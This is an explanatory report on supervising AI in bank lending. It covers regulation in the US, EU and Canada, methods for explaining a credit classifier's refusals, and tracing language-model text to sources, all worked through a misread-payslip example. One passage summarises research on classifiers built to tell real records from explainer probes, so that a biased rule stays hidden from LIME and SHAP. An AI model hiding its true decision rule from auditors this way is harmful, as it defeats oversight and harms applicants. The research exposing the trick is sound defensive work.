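Bank examiners ask about AI even though there are no binding rules on it. By the summer of 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing it in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026) in Quartz, who cited a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners pressed banks about riskier uses such as lending and customer verification, but they were mainly gathering facts and required no particular practices. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six sources in reporting that regulators were stepping up their efforts.

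New standards from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank over process and documentation, and direct them towards material financial risks instead, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A wrongly refused loan doesn't threaten a bank's finances, so an examiner who found that a lender had never tested its payslip reader might need to show that the errors were widespread, or rely on consumer law.

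Consumer law imposes one firm duty to keep evidence. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The $2,400 income figure should fall under that duty whichever kind of model produced it.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published a guide to examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). It contains questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and tiers for rating risk. Examiners don't have to use the guide, but a state-chartered bank has good reason to prepare for its questions, since the OCC's framework guides only OCC examiners.

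### Documentation and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so a system that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk whether it uses a classifier, a language model or both. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the rest fall on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

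These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit scoring. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they apply from August 2028.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Example from the loan pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date | How the reader, classifier and agent fit together, with test reports |
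| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The income read, the score and the routing |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output | The meaning of a score of 37.5; the reader's known weaknesses |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | A screen that shows the recorded income beside the payslip |
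| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Logs on a vendor's servers |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Logs on the lender's servers |

The documentation must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for. This gives a supervisor a global explanation, although the Act does not require a readable model. Under Article 13, providers must describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". An opaque classifier can comply if the deployer knows enough to interpret and use its scores properly.

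The Act sets a purpose for logs but leaves most of their content open. Logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and they must support monitoring once it is in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. A credit log that recorded only "37.5, refused" would technically contain an event, but nobody could use it to discover a misread payslip. To serve the Act's purpose, the lender should also log the $2,400, the document it came from and the version of the model that read it.

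Logs must be kept for at least six months, but a dispute over a refused loan could easily last longer. Banks keep these logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law, which may require them to keep the logs for longer. An authority can obtain the documentation and the logs from the provider by making a reasoned request.

Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output where necessary, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. It does not require a person to review every refusal. A loan officer who sees only a score of 37.5 and a button marked "override" can intervene but has no reason to. The recorded income and an image of the payslip would give the officer a reason.

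The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk if they perform only a narrow procedural task, and one of its recitals gives the example of converting unstructured data into structured data. Reading an income from a payslip and entering it on a form fits that description. A vendor that sells the payslip reader separately could use this gap to argue that it is not high-risk, provided the vendor documents its assessment. The argument is much weaker if the whole pipeline counts as one system, because the pipeline evaluates applicants and the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

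### Canada's banks and American medical software

Canada's model rules now include AI. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect for both banks and insurers on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods and covers results in general, whereas the American definition refers to quantitative estimates. Under the Canadian definition, the payslip reader would count as a model, and the lender would have to rate its risk and validate it in proportion to that risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the 2023 draft also explicitly called for validators to make sure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model.

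Medical regulators face the same problem of opaque software that changes often. In the United States, whether a program counts as a medical device can depend on whether its recommendations can be explained. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however well its output is explained. Opaque software can still be used in patient care, but its maker generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective.

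The FDA also has a way to handle frequent updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what effects the changes could have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Bank guidelines have no settled equivalent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that these guidelines often prescribe a process for changing a model without making clear what counts as a change when the model is an AI system.

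### The argument over the exemption

The American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on the grounds that the technology is advancing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a critical opinion article, accepts part of this argument. It concedes that the 2011 guidance suited deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty, which slowed careful projects.

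Technical limits also support caution. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Singapore's central bank found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative models' outputs. For some newer uses, banks may also struggle to find correct answers to test a model against. If supervisors demanded a full explanation of every generated sentence, they might in effect ban generative AI.

The exemption also does little harm while the stakes are low. The OCC has found that banks use generative and agentic AI mainly for productivity and customer service and generally keep people involved, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. But the case for the exemption will weaken if banks extend these systems to material financial decisions, as the OCC has said they may.

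American Banker objects that a framework's poor fit does not justify removing it without a replacement. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When agents work in sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread through the whole process. The refused loan is a small example, in which the exempted components, whose outputs are the hardest to explain, were the ones that failed.

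State attorneys general have taken the same side. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

The November framework only partly closes the gap. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). This omission does not affect applicants' rights under Regulation B. The complaint is stronger as a point about supervision, because the framework does not require banks to check that the reasons they give for rejections are accurate.

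Better Markets also objects that the framework omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives, but they are not required to.

The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular explanation methods, which could be obsolete within a year or two. It is a weaker reason to leave out duties that do not depend on a method, such as Regulation B's accuracy requirement. A regulator can also supervise a product that keeps changing if it approves the procedure for changing it, as the FDA does with its change plans.

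Existing supervisory powers might achieve some of this without new rules. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. American Banker expects examiners to ask banks how they test and monitor their agents, on general grounds of safety and soundness. An examiner could ask a bank to show every figure that a language model passed to a scoring model, along with its source document. The request would not depend on any particular technique, and the examiner would see the recorded $2,400 next to a payslip for $4,200.

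## Explaining a classifier's score

If the log shows an income of $2,400 and the payslip shows $4,200, the classifier received the wrong income. To give accurate reasons for the refusal, the lender must also understand how the classifier turned that income into 37.5 points, which the log does not show. The lender should first choose between a readable model and an opaque one, because a readable one makes much of the later work unnecessary.

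### Models that people can read

The scorecard is the oldest readable model in lending. Statistical credit scoring dates from 1941, and by the 1990s logistic regression had become the industry's default, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. To make a scorecard, the developer divides each input into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points.

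The points usually start from a band's "weight of evidence", which measures how common the band is among defaulters relative to other borrowers. Suppose 20% of defaulters had recently missed a payment, compared with 5% of other borrowers. The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 20/5, or about 1.39, and the regression then determines how many points to deduct for it. Anyone can add up an applicant's points by hand. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that every applicant in a band gets the same weight. Someone who has used 85% of their credit limit gets the same weight for it whether they have a clean fifteen-year credit history or a two-year history with recent arrears.

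A small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. For applicants with at most one missed payment, a very small tree would approve exactly the same people as the loan formula. The first question would be whether the applicant has missed a payment. The second would be whether debts exceed 35% of income for those who have, or 45% for those who haven't. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so a much larger tree is no longer readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 readable methods across 216 datasets. In its tests, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much more compact trees than the standard algorithm, with only slightly worse predictions.

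An additive model gives each input its own curve and sums the results:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_K(x_K)

With a generalized additive model, a credit officer can plot each feature's curve and see how many points any value adds to or subtracts from the score. Linear models and scorecards are special cases of this model, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains. One widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees.

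The loan formula is additive in the debt share D/I and missed payments M, but not in income and debt separately, because the effect of an extra dollar of debt depends on income. A developer who supplies the ratio as an input gets two simple curves, while one who supplies the raw figures needs a surface for income and debt together. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that in practice such surfaces can have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations that nobody can check against knowledge of the field. Koike restricted every surface to a simple bell shape, and the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models on six benchmarks.

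Developers can also impose a monotonic constraint, which forces the score to move in only one direction as an input rises, so that, for example, it never falls as income goes up. Without this constraint, a model fitted to noisy data might approve an applicant with an income of $3,600 and refuse the same applicant at $3,700. The lender could not then truthfully say that any income above a certain threshold would have been enough. Opaque models can be constrained in this way too. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) demonstrates its explanation method on a neural network with monotonic constraints.

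A readable model can still be wrong about borrowers. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different ways of fitting additive models can produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy. Models that used only a few inputs could also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. A sensible curve shows a validator how the model uses an input, but the validator still has to check whether another equally accurate model would do the opposite.

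### Rudin's argument and the reply from accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models. She argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person reading it cannot tell which ones.

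An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. If so, the linear model described a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS computes them.

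Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. With a readable classifier, the loan officer could have seen that income carried a lot of weight and was worth rechecking, though the classifier would not have corrected the misread payslip itself.

The point about faithfulness applies most to an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but less to a narrow statement such as "we would have approved you with an income of $3,600". The lender can check whether that statement is exactly true by running the classifier at that income, even if nobody understands the model.

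Rudin also argues that complex models often do not predict significantly better than simpler ones when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful, which challenges the usual reason for accepting opacity. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

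Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among most of the readable classifiers they tested, although the EBM had a slight lead. They tested no opaque models, so their study cannot show whether those would have been more accurate.

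The TabArena benchmark does include both kinds. *TabArena* (2025) reports that at the benchmark's launch, tuned boosted trees scored well above the EBM and also above TabPFNv2, a "tabular foundation model". Such a model trains on many tables in advance, then makes predictions for a new table by using its rows as context. Foundation models have since moved to the top of the rankings. The table gives October 2026 results for 38 classification datasets, as reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026). Each entry except LimiX-2 combines several tuned versions of the model.

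| Model | Kind | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| EBM | Additive | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Linear | Linear | 1,070 | 32.1% |

Elo ratings come from chess and reflect how often one method beats another. On the usual scale, the EBM would beat LightGBM on about a third of datasets but LimiX-2 on only about one in forty. The last column gives a better idea of how large the differences are. Switching from boosted trees to an additive model worsens the result by less than three percentage points on average, whereas giving up the best foundation model worsens it by eighteen.

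The objection based on accuracy is therefore much stronger than it was when Rudin wrote. It still does not settle the matter for a lender, because these datasets come from many fields and a benchmark average is weak evidence about one loan portfolio. In a 2015 comparison of 41 credit-scoring classifiers, ensembles, which combine many models, gained three to five points of AUC, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A gain of that size would also help some applicants, since a better model refuses fewer people who would have repaid.

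*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one, and measuring how much each step improves performance. This is good advice for a lender. If the additive model predicts almost as well as an opaque one on the lender's own data, there is little reason to take on the problems described below. A large gap is an argument for the opaque model, but the lender then needs a way to explain its scores.

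### Partial dependence and LIME

Partial dependence describes how the whole model responds to one input. The analyst takes a sample of past applicants, gives them all the same income, leaves their other figures unchanged and averages the scores. Repeating this at other incomes produces a curve:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other inputs of applicant i)

where v is the chosen income and n is the number of applicants. Suppose the sample contains two people with no missed payments, one with debts of $400 and the other with $1,600. At an income of $4,000 they would score 90 and 60, an average of 75. At $2,000 they would score 80 and 20, an average of 50. The curve would show a drop of 25 points, although one person lost 10 and the other lost 40.

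An individual conditional expectation plot reveals the difference by drawing a separate curve for each person. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention these plots among the techniques for showing what an average hides. The refused applicant's curve would cross the pass mark at an income of $3,600.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains a single score with a simple formula that holds near it. The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs them through the classifier. A linear formula is then fitted to the scores, with more weight on the copies closest to the original, and its coefficients are the explanation. For copies very close to the refused application, the result would be roughly:

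change in score ≈ 2.2 × (extra income, in $100s) − 4.2 × (extra debt, in $100s) − 10 × (extra missed payments)

The formula is accurate only for small changes. It implies that an extra $800 of income would supply the missing 17.5 points, but an applicant with an income of $3,200 would score 50.6 and still fail. Nair and colleagues warn that LIME does not work for explaining refusals when the refused and approved applicants are far apart and a straight line fits the model badly between them.

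### Shapley values for the refused loan

Shapley values can account for the whole difference in score between a refused applicant and a reference applicant who would be approved. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. Nair and colleagues treat the classifier's inputs as the players and divide the difference in score among them.

Suppose the reference applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $800 towards debts and has missed no payments, which gives a score of 80. The refused applicant scored 37.5, so there is a gap of 42.5 points to explain. The contribution of input k is

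φₖ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

where K is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out k. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from the refused applicant and the rest come from the reference applicant. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

With three inputs there are eight combinations to score:

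| Income and debt | No missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 and $800 | 80 | 70 |
| $2,400 and $800 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| $4,000 and $1,260 | 68.5 | 58.5 |
| $2,400 and $1,260 | 47.5 | 37.5 |

Reducing income from $4,000 to $2,400 lowers the score by 13.3 points if debt is still $800, but by 21 points if debt has already risen to $1,260. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so income's Shapley value is the average, −17.2. Likewise, raising the debt lowers the score by 11.5 points at the higher income and 19.2 at the lower one, so debt's value is −15.3. The missed payment always lowers the score by 10 points. The three values sum to −42.5, which equals the score's fall from 80 to 37.5.

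The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so thirty inputs would require more than a billion scores. The popular SHAP software therefore uses approximations, some of which use the structure of tree models. SHAP also usually compares an applicant with the average over many records rather than with one reference applicant.

The 17.2 points for income were calculated from the misread payslip. Repeating the calculation with the true income would show how much the misreading contributed to the refusal.

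### Counterfactuals and the smallest change

For a counterfactual explanation, the analyst searches for the application closest to the refused one that would pass, which avoids dividing up a gap. In the loan example, with nothing else changed, the application would pass if the income were at least $3,600, as the sample GDPR answer stated, or if the debt were cut to $840. Removing the missed payment would not be enough by itself, but it would lower the income needed to $2,800.

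Which change counts as smallest depends on how the analyst measures it. Cutting debt by $420 is a smaller change than raising income by $1,200, both in dollars and as a percentage. A lender that sent only the smallest change would mention only debt, and the applicant might never learn that the recorded income was wrong. The lender could instead report the smallest change to each input that would be enough on its own to change the outcome, along with the figures it used.

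Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the search to inputs that applicants can realistically change. They also caution that the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate from data. It may move when the lender retrains its model, so "we would have approved you" is safer than "we will approve you".

Anyone with access to the model can check whether a counterfactual is correct, which is a major advantage. The classifier gives a score of 55 at $3,600 and a slightly lower score at $3,599. A counterfactual makes only one claim about the model and does not show how the model works in general.

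### From Shapley values to reason codes

A reason code is a short, standard reason for a refusal. To produce reason codes from Shapley values, the lender takes the inputs that lowered the score, ranks them by how much they lowered it, and translates the top ones into phrases from its list of standard reasons.

A lender can calculate Shapley values correctly and still translate them into the wrong reasons. Income has the largest Shapley value in the loan example, so a lender that translated each input separately might list "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" first. Regulation B calls for the more accurate "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Income and debt affect the score only through their ratio, so the lender can reach this reason by adding their values. The ratio then accounts for −32.5 points and comes first, ahead of the missed payment at −10.

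Sudjianto and Burakov likewise group a card's balance, limit and utilisation. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have.

The refused applicant's Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference applicant, as the table shows. The first two reference applicants score 80, and the others score exactly 55.

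| Reference applicant's income, debt and missed payments | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, $800, 0 | −17.2 | −15.3 | −10 |
| $3,000, $600, 0 | −7.75 | −24.75 | −10 |
| $3,600, $1,260, 1 | −17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $2,400, $840, 1 | 0 | −17.5 | 0 |
| $2,400, $1,080, 0 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 |

Any of the three inputs can come first for the same classifier and the same refused application. Grouping income with debt removes most of the variation, but the missed payment still comes first in the last row.

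Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation of credit files. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency contributed most when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When the comparison group was narrowly passing applicants with more similar payment histories, credit use contributed most, because those applicants used only 27% of their available credit on average.

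Regulation B does not specify a single comparison group. Its official comments describe comparing an applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different but accurate reasons. A lender might also pick the group after seeing the results, perhaps to avoid giving an embarrassing reason. To prevent this, it should fix the comparison group in writing before it explains any refusals. It should also use an average over many applicants so that one unusual person does not determine the reasons.

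### How the methods fail

Methods can disagree about which inputs matter most. For the first reference applicant, Shapley values rank income above debt. LIME ranks debt above income, because an extra dollar of debt changes the score about twice as much as an extra dollar of income. If the analyst measures changes in percentages, the two inputs tie, since a 1% change in either moves the score by about half a point. A lender can check for such disagreements by running two methods on a sample of refusals and counting how often the leading reason differs.

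The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because the Shapley values explain the gap between two particular applicants, while LIME describes the effect of small changes around one of them. The lender needs the first kind of explanation for a refusal notice, so choosing whichever ranking looks more plausible would be a mistake.

Rankings can also change when the lender retrains its model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models, but one mid-ranked input took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

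The third-ranked input also varied. It was the latest bill in 56 of the models and the latest payment in 29. A lender that gave three reasons based on these overall rankings would have changed the third quite often. But Lin and Wang ranked inputs across all accounts, so their results do not show how often the reasons for an individual refusal would change.

Some of the variation probably comes from the data preparation, which split each month's repayment status into separate yes-or-no inputs. The most unstable input recorded one status in one month. Recombining those inputs might have produced steadier rankings. The models may also have used the inputs differently, in which case SHAP's ranking for each model was correct. Chang and colleagues' contradictory additive models show that readable models have this problem too.

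Correlated inputs create a more basic difficulty. To calculate a Shapley value, the analyst has to choose replacement values for inputs treated as absent. An interventional method draws them without regard to the applicant's other inputs, which can produce impossible records. An observational method draws them from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining inputs, which keeps the records realistic but can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

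Suppose the loan file also contains a "late payer" flag that always matches the missed-payment field, but the classifier doesn't use the flag. An observational method would give the flag half the credit for the missed payment, because knowing one reveals the other, while an interventional method would give it none. The interventional method is right here because a refusal notice has to name the factors that the lender actually considered. The lender should still group closely linked inputs so that it does not test the classifier on impossible applicants.

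A dishonest developer can exploit those unrealistic records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that distinguished real records from the artificial ones that explainers generate. The classifiers applied a biased rule, such as one based only on race, to real records and a harmless rule, based on an irrelevant input, to artificial ones. In tests on data about reoffending, community crime rates and German credit, the explanations often named the harmless input, although the biased rule decided every real case. The attack worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP.

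Someone has to build such a classifier deliberately, and a validator who can inspect the code or test the model on real records has a good chance of catching it. The result matters more to an outsider who sees only the explanations. It also gives a lender buying a model a reason to want more than the vendor's SHAP charts. As the table of reference applicants shows, a lender could also steer the reasons without changing the model.

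Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible kinds of model, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the score, even when the developer is honest. The result covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions sum to the gap in score, and linear, meaning that an input's contribution to the sum of two models is the sum of its contributions to each. SHAP has both properties.

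In the loan example above, the Shapley values depend on only eight scores, all at incomes of $2,400 or $4,000. Another classifier could give the same eight scores but give lower scores to applicants who earn between $2,500 and $2,700. Its Shapley values would be identical, so an applicant could not tell from the −17.2 for income whether an extra $200 would help or hurt.

Shapley values can still be useful in refusal notices, which only have to identify the factors that account for a score, but a lender should not present them as advice. A monotonic constraint on income would rule out the strange classifier, but the guarantee would then come from the constraint, not the Shapley value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an extra $200 would help, the lender can add $200 and run the classifier again.

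### Tests for a validator

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there are no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. The lender therefore has to set its own pass marks, preferably before anyone sees the results. The percentages below are suggested starting points and not legal thresholds.

| Test | Procedure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | Compare the opaque model with a scorecard and an additive model on applications that none of them trained on | The gain exceeds a margin set in advance and the variation between random seeds |
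| Known answer | Run the explanation software on the loan formula with the first reference applicant | −17.2, −15.3 and −10, within the expected sampling error |
| Sum | Add up the contributions for each refusal | The total matches the gap in score, apart from rounding |
| Unused input | Add a copy of an important input that the classifier never reads | The copy never appears as a reason |
| Restoration | Set each group of inputs to its reference values in turn and rerun the classifier | The first reason gives the largest improvement in at least 95% of refusals, and staff examine the rest |
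| Counterfactual | Run the application just below, at and well above the stated threshold | The classifier refuses below the threshold and approves at and above it, every time |
| Repeatability | Explain the same refusals again with the same model and new random samples | The reasons and their order stay the same in at least 99% of cases |
| Retraining | Retrain with different seeds and explain the applications that every version refuses | The first reason stays the same in at least 90% of cases |
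| Hidden rule | Change only a protected characteristic, or a close substitute such as postcode, on real applications | No change in score that the documented rule cannot explain |

The sum test is necessary but easy to pass. Software that divided the 42.5 points equally among the three inputs would pass it on every refusal but fail the known-answer test.

The restoration test is closer to the claim made in a refusal notice. If the refused applicant's debts fell to 20% of income, as in the reference case, the score would rise from 37.5 to 70. Removing the missed payment would raise it only to 47.5, so the two reasons are in the right order for this comparison. The validator should repeat the test with several reference groups that the written policy allows, to see how many notices depend on the choice of group.

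The remedy depends on which test fails. Poor repeatability usually means the software used too few samples, and more computing time may fix it. A failed retraining test is harder to fix, because equally accurate models may be refusing people for different reasons, and a better explainer would only report this more precisely. The lender can instead group related inputs, add monotonic constraints, or use the additive model it already fitted for the accuracy test. If the hidden-rule test finds a change nobody can explain, the lender should stop using the classifier until someone finds the cause.

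## Tracing a language model's text to its sources

A classifier that passed all those tests would still have scored the wrong income, because the $2,400 came from the language model that read the payslip. The same attribution methods work poorly on text generated by a language model, but a lender can often establish the text's provenance, meaning which documents or data it is based on.

### Too many inputs and no single score

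The loan classifier has three inputs, so exact Shapley values need only eight scores. A prompt containing instructions and a payslip might contain a thousand tokens, and the number of ways to include or omit them has 302 digits. Sampling would make the calculation feasible, but a comma or half a word means little by itself, so a list of a thousand tiny contributions would not help anyone find a misread income.

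The output is harder to explain than the input, because a refusal letter might contain 200 tokens, each with its own probability, whereas the classifier gives one number. Multiplying the probabilities gives a single figure for the whole letter, but even if every token had a probability of 90%, that figure would be less than one in a billion. Most of the improbability comes from wording, since "We cannot approve your loan" and "We are unable to approve your loan" count as different outputs. An attribution of the letter's probability would therefore mix the reasons for the refusal with the reasons for its wording.

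A second run might also produce a different letter, with different attributions. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) observes that Britain's safety standards for clinical software assume stable, repeatable logic, which generative models lack.

### What vendors document

An organisation can document a language model instead of explaining each output. Gigiu recommends model cards, which summarise a model's intended use, limitations and performance, along with records of where the training data came from and logs of each version and its settings. The proposal is conceptual, and its only worked example is a simulated sepsis predictor, but a lender could use the same kinds of documentation.

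A version log would identify the model version that read the payslip, so staff could rerun it. The log would also show whether the vendor had replaced the model since the lender last measured its error rate. A model card might list poor scans as a source of mistakes. A training-data summary, which the AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models, is less relevant to this case. None of these documents would explain why the model swapped two digits when it read this payslip.

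Vendors often disclose less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

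Scores fell partly because the index changed its indicators and made several of them harder to meet, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. The differences between vendors are large enough to matter to a buyer. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest.

Choosing a model with downloadable weights does not make its text traceable to its sources, because the weights are numbers learned in training and do not show what data the model learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

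### Citations that do not support the claim

Firms have more control over the documents they put in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

A citation can be wrong because the source does not support the claim, or misleading because the source supports the claim but had no influence on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the first a failure of correctness and the second a failure of faithfulness. If the refusal letter cited the payslip for an income of $2,400, the citation would be incorrect. If it cited the lender's written debt policy, the policy would support a refusal on the recorded figures, but the citation would be unfaithful because the classifier does not apply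 that policy.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

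Most of the unsupported material was extra detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. When the team searched the passages the model had read, they found enough evidence to raise the model's share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Most claims had a basis in the guidelines, although a doctor could not have confirmed all of them from the quotations. The test conditions favoured the model because the team wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there.

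Citations also affect whether readers accept a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cited its sources. The physicians judged that 60.6% of the cited sources supported the assistant's answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the assistant kept theirs in 8 of 23.

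These numbers are small, and physicians who found the assistant persuasive may also have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. The result should still concern lenders, because a loan officer who sees "$2,400 (source: payslip)" may be less likely to open the payslip.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered test in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites a public tracker that has recorded 2,203 court cases with hallucinated material, more than half of them in 2026. Invented cases are the simplest kind of error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real case may not justify the claim it is cited for, for instance because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or date.

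Automatic checkers catch many errors but also raise many false alarms. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested GPT-5 on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about six in ten warnings were wrong.

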